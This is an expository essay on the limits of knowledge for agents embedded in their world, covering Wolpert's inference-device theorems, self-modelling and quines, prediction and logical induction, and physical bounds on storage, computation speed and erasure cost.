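The purple device infers the yellow one. In row 1 the spins always match, so the purple spin correctly answers "Is yellow up?" In row 2 they are always opposite, so the purple spin correctly answers "Is yellow down?" To infer the purple device, the yellow one would need one column where the spins match in every row and another where they are opposite in every row. Neither column meets either requirement. Rearranging or enlarging the grid would not help, because a row of matching spins has to cross a column of opposite spins, and in the cell where they cross the spins would have to be both the same and different.

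Theorem 1 allows Ann to infer Ben's conclusions if he cannot infer hers. If every two devices in a group are distinguishable, at most one device can infer all the others. However, three such devices can form a ring in which each infers the next. Suppose each device has one setup that makes its conclusion match the next device's and another that makes it the opposite. Suppose also that the laws allow only histories in which an even number of the three devices have the "opposite" setup. Any two devices can then have any combination of setups, but their setups determine the third device's. Wolpert proves that no such ring is possible if all the devices' setups can vary independently at once.

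Two devices that share a setup can also infer each other. If their conclusions always match under one shared setup and always differ under another, each device can answer both questions about the other. The proof fails here because no history contains both of the conflicting setups.

### At most one universal device

Weak inference is about a single quantity, but a computer produces an output for each of many inputs, so a device that imitates one has to get every output right. Wolpert calls this strong inference. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if, for every setup x₂ of device 2 and for both questions about device 2's conclusion, device 1 has a setup that forces X₂ = x₂ and guarantees a correct answer. He compares this to a universal Turing machine's ability to run any other Turing machine's program.

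Device 1 has to force device 2's setup, much as someone testing a program has to choose its inputs. Suppose someone wants to check whether a new weather program can reproduce an old one's forecasts. She gives the old program each possible set of current conditions and checks that the new program works out what the old one will forecast. Her choice of conditions is part of the setup of a larger device, which contains the new program and strongly infers the old one.

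No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. Suppose they could, and pick any setup a of device 1. Device 2 must have a setup b that forces X₁ = a and guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Device 1 must in turn have a setup c that forces X₂ = b and guarantees Y₁ = Y₂. In any history where device 1 has setup c, device 2 has setup b, so their conclusions would have to be both the same and different.

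Wolpert calls a device universal if it strongly infers all the other devices under consideration and weakly infers all the quantities. There can be at most one, because two universal devices would strongly infer each other, which is impossible. He jokingly calls this and Theorem 1 a "monotheism theorem". There may also be no universal device, as when the quantities include every function on U, because one of those functions is the device's own conclusion, which it cannot infer. Even a universal device may be able to infer the others only one at a time.

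A physical device can be universal at only one moment. X and Y refer to particular times, so the same computer on Monday and on Tuesday counts as two devices. If it were universal on both days, the Monday device and the Tuesday device would strongly infer each other, which is impossible.

An embedded agent with finitely many setups cannot be universal if its later self is among the devices it has to infer. For a computer on Monday to infer its Tuesday self, it would need at least two setups for each of the Tuesday device's setups, one for each question about the Tuesday device's conclusion. But the two devices are copies with the same number of setups, so this is possible only if that number is infinite.

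### Replacing certainty with accuracy

Wolpert also considers devices that are usually right but not always. He assigns probabilities to the histories and scores an answer +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. For each question about Γ, he finds the setup with the highest expected score. The device's accuracy, ε, is the average of these highest scores over all the questions. If Γ has n possible values, then

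ε = (1/n) Σ max E[Y f(Γ) | X = x],

where the sum is over the n probes f, the maximum is over the setups x, and E is the expected value.

A device that is right with probability p has an expected score of 2p − 1, so always being right scores 1 and guessing by tossing a coin scores 0. An accuracy of 0.5 therefore means being right 75 per cent of the time, not 50 per cent, averaged over the questions. Accuracy also differs from mutual information, since the witness who always names the wrong face of a coin shares a full bit with it but would score −1.

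Suppose Ann's and Ben's devices have two setups each, and the setups are statistically independent and equally likely. Wolpert proves that the product of their accuracies at inferring each other, ε₁ε₂, is at most 1/4. Both accuracies can be 0.5, for instance if each device always answers one question about the other device correctly and does no better than chance on the second question.

The quantities in his proof also give a more informative limit. Call each device's setups A and B, and let z_AB be the probability that the conclusions match when Ann's device has setup A and Ben's has setup B, and so on for the other three combinations. Then

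ε₁ = ½ |z_AA + z_AB − z_BA − z_BB| and ε₂ = ½ |z_AA + z_BA − z_AB − z_BB|.

Adding these shows that ε₁ + ε₂ equals the larger of |z_AA − z_BB| and |z_AB − z_BA|. Each is a difference between two probabilities, so neither can exceed 1, and the accuracies add up to at most 1. Their product is therefore at most 1/4, which is Wolpert's bound. If Ann's device is perfectly accurate about Ben's, Ben's device can do no better than chance about Ann's.

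Wolpert notes that the bound looks like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits the product of two uncertainties in quantum physics. The two are similar only in mathematical form, since the theory of inference devices has no measure of distance or time.

The bound of 1/4 depends heavily on the two setups being equally likely. Suppose instead that each device independently has setup A nine times in ten, and that their conclusions match when both have setup A and differ otherwise. Each device then has an accuracy of 0.9, so the product of the two accuracies is 0.81, which Wolpert's more general formula allows. If one setup is rare enough, both accuracies can be as close to 1 as one likes.

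In 2017 Wolpert gave a similar example with setups that are distinguishable but not independent, and said that Theorem 1 becomes "barely true" once probabilities are included. He added that statistical independence restores strong restrictions, but this holds only if neither setup is too rare. Ann and Ben could therefore predict each other very well in daily life, provided that they are rarely in a situation where one needs to match the other's answer and the other needs to differ, as a goalkeeper and a penalty taker are at every penalty.

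### How much the proof covers

The proof does not assume that the universe is chaotic or quantum, that signals have a maximum speed, or that the device has limited computing power. It would apply to a machine that could solve the halting problem, and to a universe with finitely many possible states. But its standard for success is strict. For every probe, including one chosen by a malicious opponent, the device must have a setup that gives the correct answer in every history where that setup occurs. A device that fails this standard might still never give a wrong answer in the actual history, because nobody happens to ask a question it would get wrong.

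The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the result "always seemed pretty obvious to me", as Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes him, since being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it. He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. But he allowed that it is often useful to state an idea's assumptions formally and work out what follows. Wolpert himself called some of the proofs "almost trivial" in 2017 and said that the interest lies in their implications.

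Aaronson's objection seems right about the proof that no device infers its own conclusion, which is the liar paradox applied to a machine. It is less convincing about Theorem 1. Few people would find it obvious that if Ann can always work out what Ben concludes, he cannot always work out what she concludes, however much computing power they have.

The same article reports that there are quantities that no device in the universe can infer, which is more than Wolpert proved. His result has the weaker of the two forms in the hats example. For every device there is a quantity that it does not infer, but he also proves that for every quantity there is a possible device that infers it. The proof does not settle whether the actual universe contains such a device.

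According to the article, the physicist Philippe Binder suggested that physicists looking for unified laws can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". This doesn't follow from the proof either, because the proof concerns quantities that have different values in different histories. A law of nature holds in every history in U, so the proof doesn't rule out a device that states all the laws correctly.

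In one of Wolpert's constructions, a device can infer every quantity except its own conclusion. The universe has at least three histories, one of which is labeled u₀. The device's conclusion is "yes" in u₀ and "no" in every other history, and its setup is different in every history. To answer "Is Γ equal to 5?", the device is given the setup from some history other than u₀ in which Γ is not 5. It then answers "no", which is correct. This works for every quantity that varies among the histories other than u₀. The only quantity that does not vary among them is the one that distinguishes u₀ from all the rest, which is the device's own conclusion.

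This device isn't knowledgeable in the ordinary sense, since it gets its results by fixing the entire history and then answering "no". But it shows that the liar-style proof cannot guarantee more than one gap in what a device infers. Other devices can create more gaps. Wolpert proved in 2017 that if a distinguishable device with a genuinely different conclusion infers Ann's, there are at least three different yes-or-no quantities that her device does not infer. Two of them are her device's conclusion and the other device's conclusion.

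Wolpert defined a stricter standard, physical knowledge, to exclude devices that always answer "no". To know that the sky is blue in a set of histories, a device must weakly infer the sky's colour. Within that set, it must also answer "yes" when asked whether the sky is blue and "no" when asked about any other colour. Both impossibility results apply to physical knowledge too, because it requires weak inference.

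Physical knowledge also avoids a problem with many formal theories of knowledge, in which an agent automatically knows everything that follows from what it knows. In those theories, someone who learns the product of two huge primes immediately knows both primes. Wolpert's definition avoids this, but it allows an agent to miss even obvious consequences of what it knows. For example, a thermometer might report only whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees Celsius. When it reports "yes", it can physically know that the temperature is ten degrees without physically knowing that it is above freezing, although anyone reading it could work this out. Wolpert accepts that his definition doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "know".

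Someone who thinks that good evidence is enough for knowledge, as in Dorst's reply to Ismael, can deny that knowledge requires a device that is right in every possible history. Theorem 1 is then a much weaker argument against omniscience, since Ann and Ben can each have excellent evidence about the other. That denial helps less with the question "Is your answer no?", because the device answers it wrongly in every history, and better evidence would not change that.

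Another of Wolpert's limits comes from counting and doesn't depend on a contradictory question. Suppose a device can consider 100 questions and answer each with yes or no. There are then 200 possible combinations of question and answer. A second device would need at least 200 questions to ask whether each combination is the actual one. The first device would need at least 400 to do the same to the second, but it has only 100. Two devices with finite lists of questions therefore cannot both ask everything about what the other is asking and answering. A single device cannot ask everything about itself either, since its 100 questions are too few for all 200 combinations.

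## Why a finite agent cannot fully model itself or learn everything

An agent smaller than its world has fewer possible states than the world, so at least two states of the world must contain the agent in exactly the same state. Suppose a world consists of three bits, two of which make up the agent. The world has eight possible states and the agent has four. If the agent's bits are 0 and 1, the third bit could be 0 or 1. The agent is the same in both cases, so it has the same beliefs, and those beliefs cannot be completely right in both.

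This assumes that all eight states can occur. Suppose the agent measures the third bit by copying it into its own first bit. Only four of the eight states are then possible, and the agent's state is different in each. If all eight states were equally likely before the measurement, the agent's state shared two bits of mutual information with the state of the world, both about the agent itself. It still shares two bits afterwards, but the agent's first bit now records the third, and its earlier value is lost, because an agent can learn about the outside only by letting the outside determine part of its own state.

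### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether or not chance affects how it develops. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the reason. At least two different states of the whole system always leave the observer in the same state, so the observer cannot tell them apart. In classical physics this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system.

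In the classical case, the argument also applies to infinite observers. A mind with infinitely many internal states would still be the same in two worlds that differed only outside it. A finite agent also has limited room for records of what it has measured. Waiting doesn't remove this limit. If the three-bit world had eight possible states yesterday, an agent with four possible states today cannot have a different record for each of them.

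Breuer's theorem has the weaker of the two forms in the hats example. In a world of four bits, where Ann is the first two and Ben is the last two, Ann may be the same in two states that differ in Ben's bits, but Ben is not. Breuer draws a similar conclusion about quantum physics, where some correlations between two systems show up only when someone compares measurements of both. An observer cannot measure such correlations between itself and another system, but a second observer could.

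The theorem is about distinguishing states, so it does not guarantee that an agent has a false belief in the actual world. If the two-bit agent always assumed that the third bit is 0, it would be right in half of the possible worlds, though most people would call that luck rather than knowledge.

### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". They reason that a fully detailed model of the world would include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

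Taken literally, the saying is false, because a program can print its own complete source code. Programmers call such a program a quine. The trick also works in English:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A quine is a program that prints its own code. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) explains how a quine works by dividing it into two parts. The first part contains a description of the second and passes it to the second part. The second part works out which program would have printed the description it receives, then prints that program together with the description. This avoids an infinite regress because the second part calculates the first instead of storing a description of it.

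The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem extends this to every program. Any program can be rewritten to obtain its own full description and then use it, for example to count its own characters. Svozil (2016) concludes in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that any deterministic system able to run every possible program can contain a complete description of itself. A machine can also use a description to build things. In a passage quoted in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that above a critical size, a machine can produce others more complex than itself.

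A program's code can stay fixed while it runs, but its state includes everything in memory at a given moment. Suppose an agent has n bits and uses k of them to model its own state, while the other n − k bits can vary freely. Each version of the model fits 2^(n−k) different states of the agent. If n is 1,000 and k is 900, about 10^30 states share each version. The model is complete only if k = n, and then it takes up the whole agent and leaves no bits to read it.

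Many other kinds of self-model are possible. A computer whose memory is half empty can copy the full half into the empty half, which gives it a complete record of its state a moment earlier. It can also look up any particular bit of its current memory.

A complete model may also be small if what it describes is regular. A million zeros, for example, take only a few words to describe. Most strings of bits can't be shortened much, because there are too few short descriptions for all of them. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But the world is more regular than a typical string. One commenter on the forum version of *Embedded World-Models* points out that photographs and sound recordings compress well because the universe has a lot of structure. Another doubts that an embedded agent must be unable to hold an exact model of its environment.

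That doubt is justified. If the world began in a simple state and has followed simple deterministic laws ever since, then the starting state, the laws and the current time determine every detail of the present, including the agent. All three might be short enough to memorise. This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because only a few of the conceivable states could then occur. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately.

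To unpack such a description, the agent would have to calculate the history of a world that includes its own calculation. If a program obtains its own code and runs it to see what it will output, the copy runs another copy, and none of them ever reaches an output. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008) prove in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that even with cleverer methods, a universal computer is too slow to predict some of its own actions. Anything it can compute takes some minimum time, so if a calculation already runs in that time, the computer cannot predict the result any sooner.

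An agent therefore cannot have a self-model that takes up only part of it and gives every detail of its current state no matter what the rest of the agent stores. It can still have its complete code, a complete record of some earlier states and, in a simple enough world, a complete but compressed description of everything.

According to Calude and colleagues, von Neumann realised that a description supplied by an outsider is different from one that a system obtains by inspecting itself. A finite system can contain an outsider's description of it, but in general it cannot produce one by self-inspection. One reason is that a test can change the state of the thing tested and so spoil the next test. Another is that behaviour never determines which rule produced it. A box that has displayed 0 a million times might contain a counter that will make it display 1 next. This is a serious problem for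 an agent that can build its self-model only by watching its own behaviour. It is less serious for an agent that can read its own program, provided that what it reads is the program it is actually running.

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue for a stronger limit. Using a quantum model of how any two systems interact, they prove that no system can determine, by its own measurements, everything it can observe. Adding a part that monitors the others never completes the self-model. This also follows from counting, because the monitor is one more part to model. They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory". That word is too strong for their theorem, because an incomplete self-model can still be accurate about what it covers.

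### Learning when the truth is not on the list

Many theories of learning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and shifts probability towards those that predict its observations well. If the agent gives the true hypothesis a nonzero probability, its beliefs are said to contain a grain of truth. An embedded agent usually can't count on this, because an exact hypothesis about its world would have to include the agent and everything it will calculate.

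The agent can still predict well, as AIXI can when the true environment is missing from its list. Suppose each prediction is scored by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the agent gives a hypothesis an initial probability of 1 in 1,024, its total score will never be more than ten bits worse than that hypothesis's, however long it predicts. An agent with a list of good approximations will therefore predict almost as well as the best of them.

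Its beliefs may still never settle. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads three-quarters of the time or that it does so one-quarter of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 heads or 100 tails would be ordinary, and it would make the agent almost certain of one hypothesis. Later the lead will change sides, and the agent will become almost certain of the other. The agent will keep switching forever, although both hypotheses are false. MIRI lists other possible failures, such as poor estimates of averages and of hidden causes.

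The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory, where the problem is harder. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some probability to what the others actually do. But suppose Ann lists the strategies Ben might use and works out her best reply to that list. Her reply may be more complicated than anything on it. If Ben uses the same list to predict Ann, her actual strategy is then missing from it, and lengthening both lists makes the best replies more complicated too. Several later papers proved that various natural lists cannot contain their own best replies.

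In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give a general solution that corrects and extends one from 2016. Their list contains every strategy that a program could follow, together with the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the list. The solution relies on reflective oracles, as does the more elaborate repair of AIXI. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

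Their result shows that it is logically possible for agents to have consistent beliefs about one another. It helps a finite agent less, because the strategies are only limit-computable. A program can produce better and better approximations to them, but there is no general way to tell how close the current approximation is.

### Every predictor has a sequence that defeats it

Even an agent with unlimited memory, time and data can't learn everything if it works by following a program. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program could generate. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right.

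For every predictor, there is a sequence in which it guesses every symbol wrong. Each symbol in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the symbols before it. For example, a predictor might guess whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. Its second guess is 1, so the next symbol is 0. The symbols are now tied again, so the same two steps repeat. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every symbol wrong.

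The construction is like a counterpredictive device, except that the sequence does not react to anything. Someone could write out any length of it before the predictor started, so keeping the predictions secret would make no difference. Guessing at random doesn't help much either, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance. But no sequence defeats every predictor, because a program that generates a sequence can also be used to predict it.

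Legg's second result is that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The sequence that defeats a predictor is barely more complex than the predictor, because its program consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. If the predictor were much simpler than n, that sequence would also have a complexity below n, so the predictor would fail on a sequence it is supposed to learn.

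A predictor whose complexity is only slightly more than n bits can learn to predict any sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. It runs every program of up to that length and looks for one whose output matches the sequence so far. The number of these programs that produce symbols forever must be built into the predictor, because it determines how many programs to wait for. No general method can calculate that number, so Legg's proof shows that the predictor exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

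A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a billion random bits followed by only zeros, though it will make about half a billion mistakes first. The theorem applies only to a predictor that has to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity.

Complexity in this sense also takes little storage, since a thousand bits is only 125 characters of text. Legg shows that one fixed and fairly simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol can, at least from some point on, be reached in fewer than 2^n steps. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore extremely slow to generate, and it is hard to see how a physical process could produce one at a steady pace. But the simple predictor is even slower, because to guess the symbol after the hundredth, it may have to run about 2^101 programs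 for 2^101 steps each, or roughly 6 × 10^60 steps in all.

An embodied agent is more likely to be limited by computing time than by being too simple. Legg points out that his argument still works if complexity includes computing time, because reversing a predictor's guess takes almost none. A fast predictor can therefore be defeated by a sequence that is nearly as fast to generate.

Legg also proved that we can't use mathematics to identify the most powerful predictors. For any set of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a threshold, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. For any n above it, no proof from those axioms can show that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description,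 which contradicts the second result. Someone could still build such a predictor, but couldn't prove from those axioms that it learns all these sequences. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### Logical omniscience

An agent can also fail to know things that follow from what it already knows, like the thermometer in the discussion of Wolpert's physical knowledge. Ordinary probability theory assumes that this never happens, an assumption called logical omniscience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because any mathematical truth implies every other. The rules of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement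 that implies it, so a perfectly rational agent would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

A computer can settle that example quickly, but no computer will ever reach every digit, even though the definition of π fixes them all. An agent that can take only finitely many steps will know only some of the consequences of what it knows.

For other questions, no fixed number of steps would be enough. If a program halts, that fact follows from the rules of the programming language, because running the program proves it. An agent that knew all the consequences of those rules, and had no false beliefs, would therefore believe that a program halts exactly when it does. If the agent could always answer in a finite time, asking it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Giving up after a long wait doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Calude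 and colleagues explain, the longest running time among halting programs of a given length grows faster with length than anything a program can calculate. Svozil makes the same point about systems that contain a complete description of themselves. The description is "no entitlement to omniscience", because the system can't use it to predict everything it will do.

The halting problem is about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory and no input has 2^n possible states, so after 2^n steps it must have either stopped or begun to repeat itself. Its behavior is therefore decidable in principle, although nobody could wait that long for even a few hundred bits. Turing's result counts against strict omniscience, which includes knowing every mathematical truth. It doesn't show that any particular truth is unknowable, since where one method fails on a program, another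 may succeed.

Using probabilities instead of certainty doesn't remove the problem. MIRI notes that no program can assign probabilities to all mathematical statements in a way that is fully consistent with a rich enough theory. If one could, someone could go through the statements in order, accepting each one or its negation, whichever was more probable given those already accepted. This would produce a complete and consistent theory that a program could list, which Gödel proved cannot exist.

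### Reasoning without logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, proposes a theory of reasoning for agents that are not logically omniscient. It treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. Each day the market sets new prices, while a slow but reliable process adds to a list of proved statements.

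Traders look for patterns in the prices. A trader is any strategy whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. "Logical Induction" proves that a computer program can run one.

This requirement has many consequences. Suppose an efficient method keeps producing true statements whose proofs are very long. If the prices of these statements stayed too low, a trader could repeatedly make money by buying them and waiting for the proofs. The prices of new statements from the method must therefore approach one dollar long before their proofs appear. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the later digits of π, a logical inductor will eventually assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the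 claim that a particular later digit is a 7.

The inductor also does surprisingly well on the halting problem. If an efficient method lists programs that all halt, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the next one will halt. If the method lists programs that never halt, the inductor learns not to expect them to halt within any time limit that a program can calculate. It may never rule out that some of them will eventually halt, and Turing's proof means it could not always rule this out correctly.

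Garrabrant and colleagues also consider statements about the inductor itself, such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth a dollar; otherwise, the share is worth nothing. Over time, the prices of such statements approach 50 cents. A price that balances the market always exists because traders have to change their orders smoothly as prices change, much as the pollster in the earlier example could find a stable forecast. The paradox remains, but the inductor learns to assign the right probability, about one half, even though someone who reads the exact price can see whether the statement is true.

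The known algorithm for logical induction is inefficient, it doesn't identify which questions are worth thinking about, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that takes. *Logical Induction* compares it with Solomonoff's uncomputable ideal of prediction rather than with practical methods.

One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* argued that such ideals cannot guide embedded agents at all. A logical inductor does as well as every reasonably fast strategy only because it is allowed to run more slowly than they do, so an agent limited to fast strategies can't use it. Another replied that searching every possible game of chess is just as impractical, yet searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well. The first answered that many different methods lead to the same ideal if they run forever, so knowing the ideal doesn't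 show which of them will still work well when stopped early.

That answer seems right, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an example that supports it. A program could assign probability 0 to every statement and raise it to 1 when a proof appears. In the limit it would be right about every provable statement, but it would be useless for judging a conjecture. A logical inductor is much better because it recognises patterns before the proofs arrive. But the theory gives no useful estimate of how long it must run before the probability it assigns to a particular conjecture can be trusted.

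## What matter and energy allow a mind to store, compute and measure

Any reasoner, including a logical inductor, has to run on a physical machine. Physics limits how much a machine of a given size and energy can store, how fast it can work, and how little energy it can use to measure and erase information. Some of these limits follow from well-tested physics, and a few rest on unsettled physics. No existing machine comes close to any of them.

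### How many bits fit into a kilogram

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. In classical physics N can be infinite, since the exact position of a single particle could encode a whole library in its decimal places. In quantum physics, states that are too similar are impossible to tell apart, so a system with limited energy in a limited space should have only finitely many distinguishable ones. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit:

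I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Here, I is the number of bits, R is the radius of a sphere around the system, E is the system's total energy, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules. If the matter fits inside a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, it can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

Bekenstein arrived at the bound by considering black holes, whose entropy grows with their surface area. An object with too much entropy for its size and energy could lower the total entropy of the universe by falling into one. But the strength of gravity does not appear in the formula, and *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) explains that the bound holds in quantum field theory even without gravity, with suitable definitions of entropy and energy.

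Whether the Bekenstein bound holds depends on how its terms are defined. Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, lists many counterexamples to particular versions. In one, a region is almost certainly empty but has a small probability of containing some energy. As that probability shrinks, the average energy shrinks in proportion, but the entropy shrinks more slowly and eventually exceeds the bound. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, found a version that always holds. In quantum field theory, even an empty region has infinite entropy because of fluctuations near its boundary, so he counts only the entropy and energy that a region has in excess of empty space. He suggests that in this form the bound adds no new physical constraint. *Relative entropy for λφ^4 in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives a related version for a field that interacts with itself.

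These exceptions are unlikely to help anyone store more information in a kilogram. In the family of states for which Page calculated values, the bound fails only when 2πRE/(ħc) is below about 0.0001, and that quantity is about 2 × 10^42 for the kilogram.

A bound on entropy may not always be a bound on information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested this for messages to an accelerating receiver. The Bekenstein bound limited how many ordinary bits and quantum bits the receiver could get, but generally not how many "zero-bits", a weaker kind of quantum information. When they restricted the sender as well as the receiver, the bound applied to zero-bits too. A memory seems closer to that case, since the same body writes and reads it.

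Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives a much lower figure for a kilogram. If all the matter in his hypothetical one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" turned into radiation, the radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and could store about 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Allowing for other kinds of particle would raise this only slightly.

| One kilogram in the form of | Size | Bits |
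|---|---|---|
| anything at all (Bekenstein bound) | radius of 10 cm | at most 2.6 × 10^42 |
| hot radiation | one litre | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| ordinary matter with one bit per atomic nucleus | that of an ordinary solid | about 10^25 |
| a black hole | radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 m | 3.8 × 10^16 |

The two largest figures differ because the Bekenstein bound is an upper limit for anything of that size and energy, while Lloyd calculated what one known kind of stuff can hold. The difference in volume hardly matters. In a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres (4.2 litres), the radiation could store about 3 × 10^31 bits, which is only about a hundred-billionth of the bound according to Page's formula for hot radiation. A black hole reaches the bound exactly, but one with a radius of 10 centimetres would weigh about eleven times as much as the Earth. A kilogram would have to be far smaller than a proton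 to become a black hole, and it would then hold fewer bits than it did as a solid. So nobody knows a way to store anything like 10^42 bits in a kilogram.

### How fast energy can compute

To flip a bit, a machine has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that this takes a time of at least

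t = πħ/(2E),

where E is the system's average energy above the lowest it could have.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short version of the proof. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, each with a probability pₙ. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t has a real part, Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ), and an imaginary part, −Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ). Both are zero when the two states are fully distinguishable. For x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the energies makes the cosine and sine terms zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), where E is the average energy. Rearranging gives the limit t ≥ πħ/(2E).

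A machine with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. For Lloyd's laptop this is about 5.4 × 10^50. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

The theorem is as secure as quantum mechanics. Lloyd notes that experimental quantum computers already flip bits at this speed, if one counts only the energy of the interaction that flips them. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) adds that a system with a nonzero probability of being in each of its possible states can never quite reach the limit.

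The 10^50 figure is less secure because it assumes that the laptop can compute with all the energy in its mass. In ordinary matter, nearly all of that energy stays in the atomic nuclei and isn't available for computing. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary atoms could perform about 10^40 operations per second. His laptop would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, it would have to give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

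Each bit in such a machine could flip about ten billion times before light crossed the case, so the laptop would be much more useful for problems that split into many separate parts than for a long chain of reasoning. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that a gravitational effect reduces Lloyd's figure by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing, and to about 10^42 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer that performs one operation at a time. This argument combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and there is no complete theory of the two together yet.

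### What forgetting costs

Computing requires energy but doesn't have to use it up. In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must turn some energy into heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this is true only of operations that lose information.

Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains the reasoning. The laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the difference has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules nearby. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If the entropy leaves as heat at temperature T, erasing a bit costs at least

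kT ln 2,

which is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

Operations that lose no information have no minimum heat output. Flipping a bit is reversible, and so is copying a bit into an empty register, because subtracting the original from the copy empties the register. Bennett proved in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input. The heat produced per step then approaches zero as the machine runs more slowly.

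How much heat a computer must release under Landauer's limit therefore depends on how it is built and programmed. An agent could think with almost no heat by working slowly and undoing its intermediate calculations afterwards. But if it kept observing a world that it couldn't fully predict, its finite memory would eventually fill up, and it would have to release heat by erasing old records to make room for new ones.

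*Information erasure without an energy cost* (2010) concludes that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is zero. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that erasure can instead require a change in the angular momentum of a collection of spinning particles. The entropy of the surroundings still has to rise.

### Maxwell's demon

In a letter of 1867, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being with very good eyesight who guards a small door between two vessels of gas. The being opens the door only for selected molecules, so that the fast ones collect in one vessel and the slow ones in the other. One vessel becomes hotter and the other colder, although the being has done no work. This would break the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Maxwell thought that only a lack of cleverness stops people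 from doing this. If he was right, a mind that knew enough could get unlimited useful energy out of lukewarm air.

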